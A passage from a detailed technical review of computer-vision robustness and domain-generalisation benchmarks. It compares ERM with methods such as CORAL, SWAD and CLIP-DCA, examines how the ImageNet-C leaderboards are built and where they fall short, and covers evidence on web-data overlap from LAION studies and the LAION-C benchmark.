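Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any model-selection rule, but their own table shows CORAL 1.8 points ahead with leave-one-domain-out validation. The seven-dataset average makes the methods look more alike than they are, because nearly all of them tie on the two MNIST datasets. On the other five, with training-domain validation, CORAL averages 64.6% to ERM's 63.3% and is ahead on every one. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant, but this pattern fits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's advice that practitioners use either ERM or CORAL.

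There is stronger evidence that earlier papers had overstated their progress. RSC, a method from 2020, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but scored 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below ERM. Switching from ResNet-18, which some earlier work had used, to the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points on average, four times CORAL's lead.

Many of the methods add a penalty to plain training (ERM) and behave like ERM when the penalty's weight is close to zero. A hyperparameter search can therefore bring a poor method up to ERM's level by choosing a very small weight, which explains some of the ties. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that a negative result holds only for the settings tested, and that better implementations might still beat ERM. They doubt whether the datasets are realistic, since someone who needed to classify cartoons could just label a few, and suggest using medical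 images from different hospitals instead.

### WILDS: new hospitals and new camera traps

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets whose domains come from how the data were actually collected. One of them, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The model has to identify 182 animal species, and is tested on photographs from cameras that supplied no training images. Lighting, background, camera angle and the mix of animals all vary between cameras. Camelyon17 has 455,954 small image patches from lymph node slides, taken at five hospitals. The model has to detect tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, where staining and scanning may differ.

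| Dataset and measure | ERM, familiar domains | ERM, new domains | CORAL, new domains | IRM, new domains | Group DRO, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |

Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species, then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. In Camelyon17, half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. ERM loses more than half its advantage over guessing when the hospital changes.

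CORAL does slightly better than ERM on new camera traps (iWildCam) and worse on the new hospital (Camelyon17), although the Camelyon17 scores vary by six to eight points between repeated runs. Nine of the ten WILDS datasets involve new domains, and iWildCam is the only one of the nine where CORAL, IRM or Group DRO beats ERM. (On one of the nine, a set of wheat photographs, Koh and colleagues tested Group DRO but not CORAL or IRM.) Group DRO beats ERM only on the tenth dataset, a set of online comments, where it raises the lowest accuracy for any demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%. All of those groups were in the training data, which is the situation Group DRO was designed for.

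WILDS also offers a better way to choose a model. In its iWildCam dataset, the validation photographs come from cameras used in neither training nor testing, so researchers can pick the model that performs best on unfamiliar cameras without looking at the test domain. This requires more domains than the four in PACS.

The table's familiar-domain and new-domain scores come from different images, so some of the drop could arise because the new images are harder. This is unlikely for iWildCam, which assigns a large number of cameras to the two sets at random, but the Camelyon17 comparison depends on a single new hospital. Koh and colleagues included only datasets where ERM did much worse on the shifted data. They left out others, such as one of driving scenes from different places, because performance hardly dropped. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can seriously reduce performance, but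 it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Does anything beat ERM now?

Results from 2025 and 2026 do not establish that any specialised method consistently beats ERM with modern pretrained models. The strongest evidence of progress beyond ERM still comes from ResNet-50, starting with SWAD. Cha and colleagues report that SWAD raised average accuracy on the five main benchmarks from 63.3% to 66.9%, with gains on all five. Adding CORAL, which aligns the domains, raised the average only to 67.3%, so alignment added little to SWAD's parameter averaging.

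The ERM scores in that comparison come from DomainBed, and Cha and colleagues note that DomainBed's models went through DomainNet's images less than twice. Newer papers often train for longer on DomainNet. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, uses 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 5,000 on the other benchmarks. Part of a method's lead on DomainNet could therefore come from extra training. But SWAD's average gain on the other four benchmarks is about three points.

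SWAD minimises the same loss as ERM and ignores domains, so whether it counts as beating ERM depends partly on definitions. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes ERM++, a stronger baseline in which Teterwak and colleagues combined parameter averaging with a warm-up period for the final classifier and more careful fine-tuning. A new method that beats the ERM of 2021 may not beat ERM++.

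*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes a more recent comparison on PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. With ResNet-50, ERM averages 59.8%, and the best of the older methods, SAGM, which also looks for flat minima, reaches 61.9%. Replacing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, raises ERM to the same 61.9%, although its accuracy on TerraIncognita falls from 47.2% to 42.0%. CORAL averages 58.1% in this table, below ERM, but 61.0% on the same four datasets in DomainBed. That difference of almost three points is larger than most of the improvements that new papers claim.

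A method's measured improvement also depends on how accurate the baseline is. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home. In those tests the pretrained network stays frozen, and ERM gets only 62.2% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for a fully trained ResNet-50. When the researchers trained the whole network and tested on photographs, their method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They point out that photographs leave little room for improvement because the network had already learned from ImageNet.

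Larger pretrained models leave even less room for improvement over ERM. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used a linear classifier with several pretrained models to compare ERM on PACS with DI-ERM, a version that is also given each test image's domain. This information raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 model, but by only 0.2 points with a large one. With a large CLIP model, both methods scored 98.6%. If CLIP's training images from the web already covered the styles in PACS, such scores are weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar domains.

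Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that specialised methods can still help, but that the benefit doesn't show on the usual benchmarks because they are too easy for CLIP. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, scoring each one by how much its images and class names differed from ImageNet's. Forcing CLIP's image features to be the same in every domain gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. Son and colleagues think this makes the model lose useful features it learned in pretraining.

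Their own method, CLIP-DCA, instead trains CLIP to recognise image styles while keeping style information out of the classification. It adds a second output for style, trained on 4,096 generated images in 512 styles, and penalises any correlation between the style and class outputs. On the datasets least like ImageNet, CLIP-DCA did significantly better than other ways of fine-tuning CLIP, but on the more familiar ones all the methods did about equally well. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, with one size of CLIP and one training dataset, and many of the test sets also introduce new classes. The results are evidence that a method can help on unfamiliar data, but they don't show that CLIP-DCA would beat a well-tuned ERM in leave-one-domain-out tests.

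## Who keeps the leaderboards, and what do their rankings compare?

The best known public leaderboards for these benchmarks are a table that Hendrycks and Dietterich keep on GitHub, RobustBench, the WILDS leaderboard and Papers with Code. Only the GitHub table holds the network and its training data fixed, so its rows mostly compare training methods. On the other three, networks also differ in size, design or training data, and these differences often affect the score more than the method does. The lists are incomplete. The lowest published mCE as of late 2026 appears to be 19.6, from *DINOv3* (2025), a report on a network from Meta, but the lowest in the preserved Papers with Code table is 28.2.

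### The GitHub table

Hendrycks and Dietterich accept only results from a ResNet-50 for their ImageNet-C leaderboard. The model must be trained on the standard ImageNet training set and take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Anyone who beats the best score can submit the result through a GitHub pull request. The table has ten rows, with mean corruption error (mCE) ranging from 53.6 for DeepAugment with AugMix to 76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50. It also lists each method's error on clean images and marks the entries that combine several techniques.

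Clean error helps explain some of the scores. Assemble-ResNet50, in second place, has an mCE of 56.5 and a clean error of 17.9%, six points lower than the ordinary network's 23.9%. Part of its advantage on corrupted images must come from making fewer mistakes in general. This can't be true of DeepAugment with AugMix, because its clean error of 24.2% is slightly higher than the ordinary network's.

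Two rows can be hard to compare even when they use the same network. Patch Uniform, an augmentation method, has an mCE of 74.3, which is 6.3 points better than the 80.6 its developers got from their own ordinary ResNet-50, but only 2.4 points better than the table's result for ordinary training. Hendrycks and Dietterich point this out below the table. They also advise readers to check each method's results on all 15 corruptions, because some methods help mainly with noise.

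The maintainers last changed the project's files in August 2022. At that point, the table did not include the score of 51.3 that DeepAugment and PRIME had reached in December 2021.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduces a leaderboard mainly for adversarial robustness, with a separate track for common corruptions. Submitters run their model through a shared test program and provide the model, publicly or privately, so others can repeat the measurement. Models must not produce random outputs or run an optimisation while classifying. The second condition appears to exclude methods such as Tent, which keep training on the test images.

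The ImageNet corruption track offers 12 models for download. It ranks them by average accuracy on corrupted images, not by mCE, so AlexNet's errors don't affect the order. DeiT-B, a vision transformer, comes first with 67.6%, and the smaller DeiT-S is second with 62.9%. The best ResNet-50, trained with a method called NoisyMix, reaches 53.3%. The ranking can't show how much the training method and the network each contribute to the 14-point gap between DeiT-B and this ResNet-50.

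RobustBench also lists clean accuracy, which matters near the bottom of the ranking. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images classifies 39.9% of corrupted images correctly, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 39.5%. On clean images, they score 60.1% and 76.7%. The stylised network therefore loses far less accuracy to corruption, but it is only about as accurate as the ordinary one on corrupted images.

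Small details of the test can change the rankings. RobustBench used to enlarge each ImageNet-C image to 256 pixels and crop it back to 224, although the stored files are already that size. When Croce and colleagues removed this step in May 2022, the top two models swapped places. That month they also added results on ImageNet-3DCC, the set with depth-based corruptions, because existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C. They still sort the list by ImageNet-C accuracy.

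The newest models on the ImageNet track come from an April 2022 paper. The list does not include DeepAugment with PRIME, for which Modas and colleagues had reported 59.9%, well above NoisyMix.

### The WILDS leaderboard

Koh and colleagues created the WILDS leaderboard to track progress in both training algorithms and network designs. Their software fixes how each dataset is divided and scored, but entries may use different networks, which can change the scores considerably. Wizwand, a separate website that collects benchmark results, lists plain ERM three times in its table for camera-trap photographs, *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*. ERM's macro F1 on new cameras is 33.3 in one team's re-run, 38.5 with a network called PNASNet and 41.4 with ViT-L, a large vision transformer. A version of CORAL scores 34.6 in the same table, so it looks better or worse than ERM depending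 on which ERM entry it is compared with. The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same network.

A later update added unlabelled images to eight of the datasets. According to WILDS, old and new results remain directly comparable because the labelled data and the measures stayed the same. However, a newer method may have trained on unlabelled images that the older ones never had. MillionTrees, a benchmark for detecting trees in aerial images, labels entries "non-standard" if they depart from certain rules, for example by using unlabelled data from outside. Its *Submission guidelines* require every entry, including these, to report at least three random seeds and forbid using the test set for training or model selection.

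### Papers with Code and its labels

Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and ranked published results by task, ran from 2018 to July 2025. Copies of its tables survive. A June 2026 copy of Papers With Code 2's *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* table has 41 entries. The largest version of DINOv2 ranks first at 28.2, and the ordinary ResNet-50 ranks last at 76.7.

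"Domain generalization" is a loose label for these results. On PACS or Office-Home, a method trains on several domains and can compare them. An ImageNet-C entry normally trains on one pool of photographs without domain labels and is tested on damaged versions of similar photographs. With only one domain, CORAL has nothing to align, and Group DRO's worst-domain loss is the same as ERM's average loss. None of the 41 entries is IRM, CORAL, Group DRO or SWAD, so the table does not show whether domain generalisation methods beat ERM. Other researchers also use the label this way. Hendrycks and Dietterich tagged their GitHub project with it, and *DINOv3* puts ImageNet-C under "Domain Generalization from ImageNet".

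Papers With Code 2 also lists the benchmark under a second heading, *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C*, which has 57 entries, made up of the same 41 plus 16 that adapt to the test images. EfficientNet-L2 with the robust pseudo-labels of Rusak and colleagues ranks first, at 22. The table has no column for adaptation, so readers have to identify the adapted models by abbreviations such as "RPL" and "ENT" in their names. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 appears five times, with scores from 50.5 to 76.7, depending only on how it adapts and to how many images. A third heading, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C*, starts with the same two EfficientNet-L2 entries.

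The choice of score can also reverse the order of two models. FAN-L-Hybrid, a vision transformer trained with a method called STL, has an mCE of 42.1, well ahead of the 49.95 for a ResNet-50 that combines PRIME with a modified convolution layer, PushPull-Conv. But the ResNet-50 is slightly ahead, with 69.4% against 69.2%, in the top-1 accuracy version of Papers With Code 2's *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C*. The weights in the mCE can't explain this, because an mCE of 49.95 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 60%. The 69.4% must come from a different measurement.

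### What varies between the 41 rows

The table below shows 12 of the 41 entries. "Extra data" is the site's own column for training data beyond the standard set.

| Rank | Model | mCE | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DINOv2, ViT-g | 28.2 | yes |
| 2 | CAFormer-B36, ImageNet-21K, 384 pixels | 30.8 | yes |
| 3 | MAE with DAT, ViT-H | 31.4 | no |
| 4 | DINOv2, ViT-L | 31.5 | yes |
| 5 | CAFormer-B36, ImageNet-21K | 31.8 | yes |
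| 6 | MAE, ViT-H | 33.8 | no |
| 12 | ConvNeXt-XL, ImageNet-21K | 38.8 | yes |
| 18 | CAFormer-B36 | 42.6 | no |
| 19 | DINOv2, ViT-B | 42.7 | yes |
| 27 | ResNet-50, PushPull-Conv and PRIME | 49.95 | no |
| 31 | DINOv2, ViT-S | 54.4 | yes |
| 41 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 | no |

**Model size** has a very large effect. DINOv2 comes in four sizes, and its mCE falls from 54.4 for the smallest (ViT-S), which ranks 31st, to 28.2 for the largest (ViT-g), which ranks first. The smallest version does worse than a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and PRIME trained only on ImageNet. All 12 ResNet-50 entries rank 27th or lower.

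**Extra training data** helps in every case where the table lists the same model with and without it. The extra set is usually ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection with about 21,000 classes. The improvement ranges from 4.6 points for a vision transformer with "pyramid" adversarial training to 11.3 for ConvFormer-B36. Seven of the top ten entries used extra data. The table marks extra data only as "yes" or "no", so DINOv2, which used 142 million images, has the same "yes" as Stylized ImageNet, which ranks 39th and whose extra data are presumably the artworks that supply the styles.

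**Resolution** also differs. CAFormer-B36 improves from 31.8 to 30.8 when its input images are 384 pixels wide. Enlarging ImageNet-C's 224-pixel images adds no detail, but a network may still classify the larger versions better.

Augmentation can make the training images resemble the test images. Of the 41 entries, only ConvNeXt-XL has a note about this, "augmentation overlap with ImageNet-C", which is the kind of statement Hendrycks and Dietterich asked for. The other 40 may also overlap, but the table has no column for it, so a reader has to check each paper.

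In the DINOv2 entries, only a linear classifier on top of a frozen image network is trained on ImageNet's labels, whereas all the parameters of a ResNet-50 with AugMix are trained on those labels. The first two rows of the table differ in design, training data, resolution and training procedure, so the 2.6-point gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

The table also contains some plain mistakes. DrViT and DiscreteViT come from the same paper and have the same score, 46.22, so they look like one result entered twice. "Group-wise Inhibition" is listed with an mCE of 69.6, but according to the GitHub table that score belongs to the method combined with extra data augmentation. The method alone scores 75.3, barely better than ordinary training.

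### Which pairs of rows say something about a method?

Two rows support a conclusion about a method only if little else differs between them. A few pairs come close.

| Change | mCE before | mCE after |
|---|---|---|
| CAFormer-B36: add ImageNet-21K | 42.6 | 31.8 |
| ConvFormer-B36: add ImageNet-21K | 46.3 | 35.0 |
| ConvFormer-B36 to CAFormer-B36, no extra data | 46.3 | 42.6 |
| ConvFormer-B36 to CAFormer-B36, both with ImageNet-21K | 35.0 | 31.8 |
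| ResNet-50 with PRIME: add a consistency penalty | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME: add DeepAugment | 57.5 | 51.3 |
| ResNet-50 with APR-SP: add DeepAugment | 65.0 | 57.5 |
| MAE, ViT-H: add DAT | 33.8 | 31.4 |

Each of the first seven comparisons uses results from a single paper, so the rest of the training was probably similar. CAFormer, which adds attention layers to ConvFormer's convolutional design, beats ConvFormer by 3.7 points without extra data and by 3.2 with it. These two similar gains suggest, more strongly than one would, that the design itself helps.

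Adding DeepAugment to ordinary training lowers the mCE by 16.3 points. Adding it to PRIME lowers the score by only 6.2 points, and adding it to APR-SP, an augmentation method that recombines the frequency components of images, lowers it by 7.5. Much of DeepAugment's benefit must therefore overlap with theirs.

The evidence for DAT (discrete adversarial training) is weaker, because the two MAE scores come from different papers. They differ by 2.4 points, less than the 3.9 points between the two ordinary ResNet-50s on the GitHub page, which scored 76.7 and 80.6. PushPull-Conv improves on PRIME alone by 7.5 points, which is harder to attribute to the training recipe, but those scores also come from different papers. The best test of either method is a comparison with a baseline that the same team trained with the same settings.

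Unlike the GitHub table, the Papers with Code table doesn't give clean error, so even its most closely matched pairs don't separate better recognition in general from better resistance to image corruption. For example, pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowers CAFormer's mCE by 10.8 points, but the table doesn't show how much of this comes from each.

### After Papers with Code

The ImageNet-C record on Papers with Code had nearly stopped growing before Meta, which owned the site, shut it down. Only two of the dated results in the 41-row table come from papers published after April 2023, one in January 2024 and one in August 2024. *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, by the competing tracker CodeSOTA, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July and reports that the old address redirected visitors to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The data remain in a GitHub archive, which Papers With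 Code 2 used to rebuild its tables. OpenCodePapers' *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* lists many of the same results under the same heading.

In May 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face relaunched Papers with Code at a new address. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), written a week after the launch, he explains that anyone can submit a paper and that AI then adds tags for its task and method, a link to its code and its benchmark results. The site had about 3,000 results by then, starting with models in Hugging Face's own software library. A leaderboard there can show several measures side by side, so an ImageNet-C table could give clean error next to mCE. But Rogge's article doesn't mention ImageNet-C or domain generalisation. If the site adds them, the software will have to record details that the old table left out, such as the extra augmentation in the Group-wise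 Inhibition result.

ImageNet-C appears on Wizwand, but its results are spread over at least 25 tables with different measures. Some cover only the highest severity level, some cover a single corruption, and others concern attacks on models that adapt. In one table the best accuracy on defocus blur is 100%, which is hardly believable for a 1,000-class test. The best mCE is 28.3 in the main mCE table but 77.6 in *Robustness on ImageNet-C (All Corruption Types)*, and the latter is worse than the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50. First place means very little in a table that contains only a few results from one line of research.

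### The best published score

DINOv3 appeared in August 2025, a few weeks after Papers with Code closed. Its vision transformer with seven billion parameters has an mCE of 19.6, which corresponds to an average error of roughly 15% on corrupted images, compared with 11.6% on clean ones. This mCE is lower than EfficientNet-L2's 22, which required adaptation. As with DINOv2, the image network stays frozen and a linear classifier learns ImageNet's classes.

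*DINOv3* compares nine networks under the same procedure, which makes its table more informative than the Papers with Code ranking.

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
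| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |

Clean accuracy doesn't explain this order. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its mCE is more than ten points higher. Size doesn't explain it either, since Web-DINO also has seven billion parameters and EVA-CLIP has 18 billion. The networks also differ in their training images and objectives, and *LAION-C* points out that large web collections already contain blur and compression damage. The comparison therefore shows which network does best on this test, but not why.

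DINOv2 scores 24.1 in this table, but the Papers with Code table has 28.2 for a network of the same size. That difference of 4.1 points is bigger than the gap between first and fourth place in the preserved table. The newer test uses a version with a few extra input tokens, called registers, and enlarges the images to 448 pixels. The researchers also chose the classifier's training settings by its accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, which are the clean originals of the photographs in ImageNet-C. This probably improved the scores only slightly, because there were just 30 combinations of settings to choose from, and it applies to all nine networks. *CanViT* (2026) notes that Meta released the seven-billion-parameter network with an ImageNet classifier attached, so outsiders can check the result without training a classifier.

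Missing entries can make a result look like a record when it isn't one. Papers With Code 2 puts a "SOTA" (state of the art) badge on results that led the table when they came out. The vision transformer RVT-B* has this badge for its 46.8 in May 2021, but the larger of the two networks pretrained on Instagram images had already reached 45.7 in 2020 without adapting, and nobody had entered it. RVT-Ti*, a smaller model from the same paper, has a badge for 57, although DeepAugment with AugMix had scored 53.6 a year earlier. That result is the best on the GitHub table but is missing from Papers with Code.

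A researcher who relied on the preserved table in 2026 could likewise announce a record with an mCE of 27, more than seven points worse than DINOv3's 19.6. DINOv3's score is lower than every mCE on the lists described here, but nobody maintains a list of all published results, so a better score could easily have gone unrecorded.

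## Are the tests still unfamiliar to models trained on web data?

Many robustness tests are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on images from the web. The evidence is clearest for drawings and paintings. When researchers left them out of a CLIP model's training data, its accuracy on such images fell by more than half. The evidence is weaker for blur, noise and the other corruptions in ImageNet-C. Web data contain images with such corruptions, but it is still unclear how much they raise the scores.

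A test measures generalisation only if the training data lacked images like those in the test. ImageNet-C may not meet this condition for a model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Such a collection includes blurred snapshots, grainy night scenes, heavily compressed files, sketches and paintings. A high score could mean that the model generalises to unfamiliar images, or only that it was trained on similar ones.

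### Copies of test images

The most direct form of exposure is a copy of a test image in the training data. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION for copies of ImageNet's validation images. They compared images by their CLIP features, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and counted pairs scoring at least 0.98 as identical and those between 0.95 and 0.98 as near-identical. In a trial with images they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered, the 0.95 threshold detected only 16% of the altered copies, so LAION probably holds more copies than they found.

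They then tested OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP trained on LAION, without any fine-tuning.

| ImageNet validation images | Number | OpenCLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.2% |
| With an identical image in LAION | 271 | 60.2% |
| With a near-identical image in LAION | 2,281 | 67.7% |

The model does much better on images that have a near-identical counterpart, but there are few of them. Leaving out both groups would lower its overall accuracy only from 54.2% to 53.5%. The table may also overstate how much a copy helps, because photographs that turn up repeatedly on the web may be typical, easy pictures of their class. With only 271 identical images, chance alone could produce a difference of almost six points.

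Ramos and colleagues found that 789 of ImageNet's validation images have an identical copy in its training set, 778 of them under a different label. A ResNet-50 classified all 11 images with matching labels correctly, but only 29.2% of the others, presumably because it had learned the conflicting label. Removing all 789 from the validation set raises its accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%. ImageNet-C uses the same 50,000 validation photographs, so even models trained only on ImageNet have seen some of them in uncorrupted form.

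### Removing the closest matches

Training images may also help without being copies. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested a CLIP model trained on LAION on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes. The model correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a near-copy there.

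To find out how much the similar images mattered, they removed them and trained CLIP again:

1. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what was left.

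If the ImageNet image closest to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to it, every LAION image with a similarity to the sketch above 0.6 is removed. After this is done for every test image, the remaining data are no closer to the test set than ImageNet is, so a model trained on them gets no more help from close matches than an ordinary ImageNet model does.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this separately for six test sets. Before any removal, the model had the accuracy in the fourth column.

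| Test set | What it contains | LAION images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | the standard test photographs | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | objects in unusual positions or from unusual angles | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
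| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |

Accuracy fell noticeably only on the two artistic sets, which also had by far the most close matches in LAION. Even on those sets, the retrained CLIP kept most of its accuracy. A model trained only on ImageNet with 68% accuracy on its photographs would be expected to get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, but the retrained CLIP got 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches are one factor in CLIP's performance but not the main one, and that CLIP learns more general features from large and diverse data.

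This procedure removed only sketches that closely resembled a test image, so many others stayed in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that removing all sketches would require an almost perfect sketch detector, and that someone would first have to decide whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

### Removing a whole style of image

A year later, several of the same researchers built such a detector for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A natural image keeps the fine texture of a photograph, while a rendition, such as a sketch, painting or graphic, has flat or simplified textures. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and made them strict enough that 98% of the validation images the classifiers selected were of the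 right kind. They then used the classifiers to build two training sets, LAION-Natural with about 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million.

By this strict count, renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 data after close matches to all six test sets were removed, so the earlier experiment had left most of the renditions in place.

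The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of about 57 million images that differed in how many renditions they contained.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
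| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The scores are averages over five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five domains of DomainNet. The researchers first used their classifiers to remove images of the wrong kind from these sets. For example, in a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet's original painting domain, 101 were natural images. The model trained only on natural images scores 22.0% on the original rendition sets, which is higher than its score on the filtered sets because the stray natural images raised it.

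Including renditions in the training data more than doubles a model's accuracy on renditions and lowers its accuracy on natural images by about one point. A model trained only on natural images still gets 17.8% of renditions right, compared with less than 1% for guessing. It does generalise to renditions, though much less than CLIP's usual scores suggest, so the abstract goes a little too far when it says that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

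The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. CLIP can still do well when the sketches most similar to the test images are removed from its training data, as long as plenty of other sketches remain.

The filter in the 2024 experiment may have changed which objects appear in the training data as well as their style, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for this. It also discarded almost two thirds of LAION-200M as ambiguous. The models were fairly small, and the largest training set had about a seventh as many images as LAION-400M. On most sets of renditions, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on an equally large random sample. But this loss of accuracy was similar at every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect the result to hold for larger datasets.

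### LAION-C and its six distortions

A detector for blurred or compressed images would be harder to build, since many ordinary web images are slightly blurred and most are compressed. In *LAION-C* (2025), Fanfei Li, Thomas Klein and colleagues changed the test rather than the training data, designing six distortions so artificial that they should hardly appear even in web data.

Despite its name, LAION-C consists of distorted ImageNet validation photographs. It groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs in each. Applying six distortions at five strengths gives 131,040 test images. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

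The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The table gives the best average accuracy across the five strengths among the 16 image classifiers with published individual scores.

| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
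| Vertical lines | redraws the image with short, bent line segments | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Geometric shapes | covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | pastes on small patches from other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |

A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9% over all six distortions. The best model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%.

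### How unfamiliar is LAION-C?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. Each has a weakness.

"LAION-C: An Out-of-Distribution Benchmark for Web-Scale Vision Models" describes a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, which easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The search shows that such images exist in LAION, but not how common they are. LAION-C's own Mosaic and Glitched distortions resemble photo mosaics and glitch art, which are also established styles on the web, and the code for Glitched was inspired by a public program that makes glitch art.

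Li and colleagues also found LAION-C more difficult. Models' scores levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, but varied widely on LAION-C. However, a difficult image isn't necessarily unfamiliar. Extreme blur makes a photograph hard to recognise however many blurred photographs a model has seen. LAION-C was also bound to be hard because Li and colleagues set the distortion strengths so that, at the top level, either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

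Finally, they measured the distance between the collections with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This compares the average features $\mu$ of two sets of images and the covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of those features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is the most objective of the three comparisons, but it compares whole collections. A few thousand mosaics among LAION's 400 million images would barely change the collection's averages, but a model might still learn from them, as the network in Mintun and colleagues' experiment learned from rare examples of impulse noise.

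The evidence makes it likely that LAION-C is less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C. It doesn't show that exposure explains their high ImageNet-C scores, because Li and colleagues did not train a model on web data free of blur and noise. Exposure alone is also not enough for a good score, since the CLIP-type model that Zeng and colleagues tested got only 24.5% on ImageNet-C without adaptation.

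ImageNet-C and LAION-C also rank models in a fairly similar order. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. In about 83% of pairs of these models, the one that does better on ImageNet-C also does better on LAION-C.

A model's training method can provide practice too. EVA and BEiT models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this could help them recognise covered objects. The Stickers scores fit this suggestion. The four listed EVA and BEiT models score between 34.6% and 53.4%, while none of the other 12 classifiers scores above 24.6%. The pattern does not extend to Geometric shapes, where both BEiT models score below 12%.

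### Can anyone solve it?

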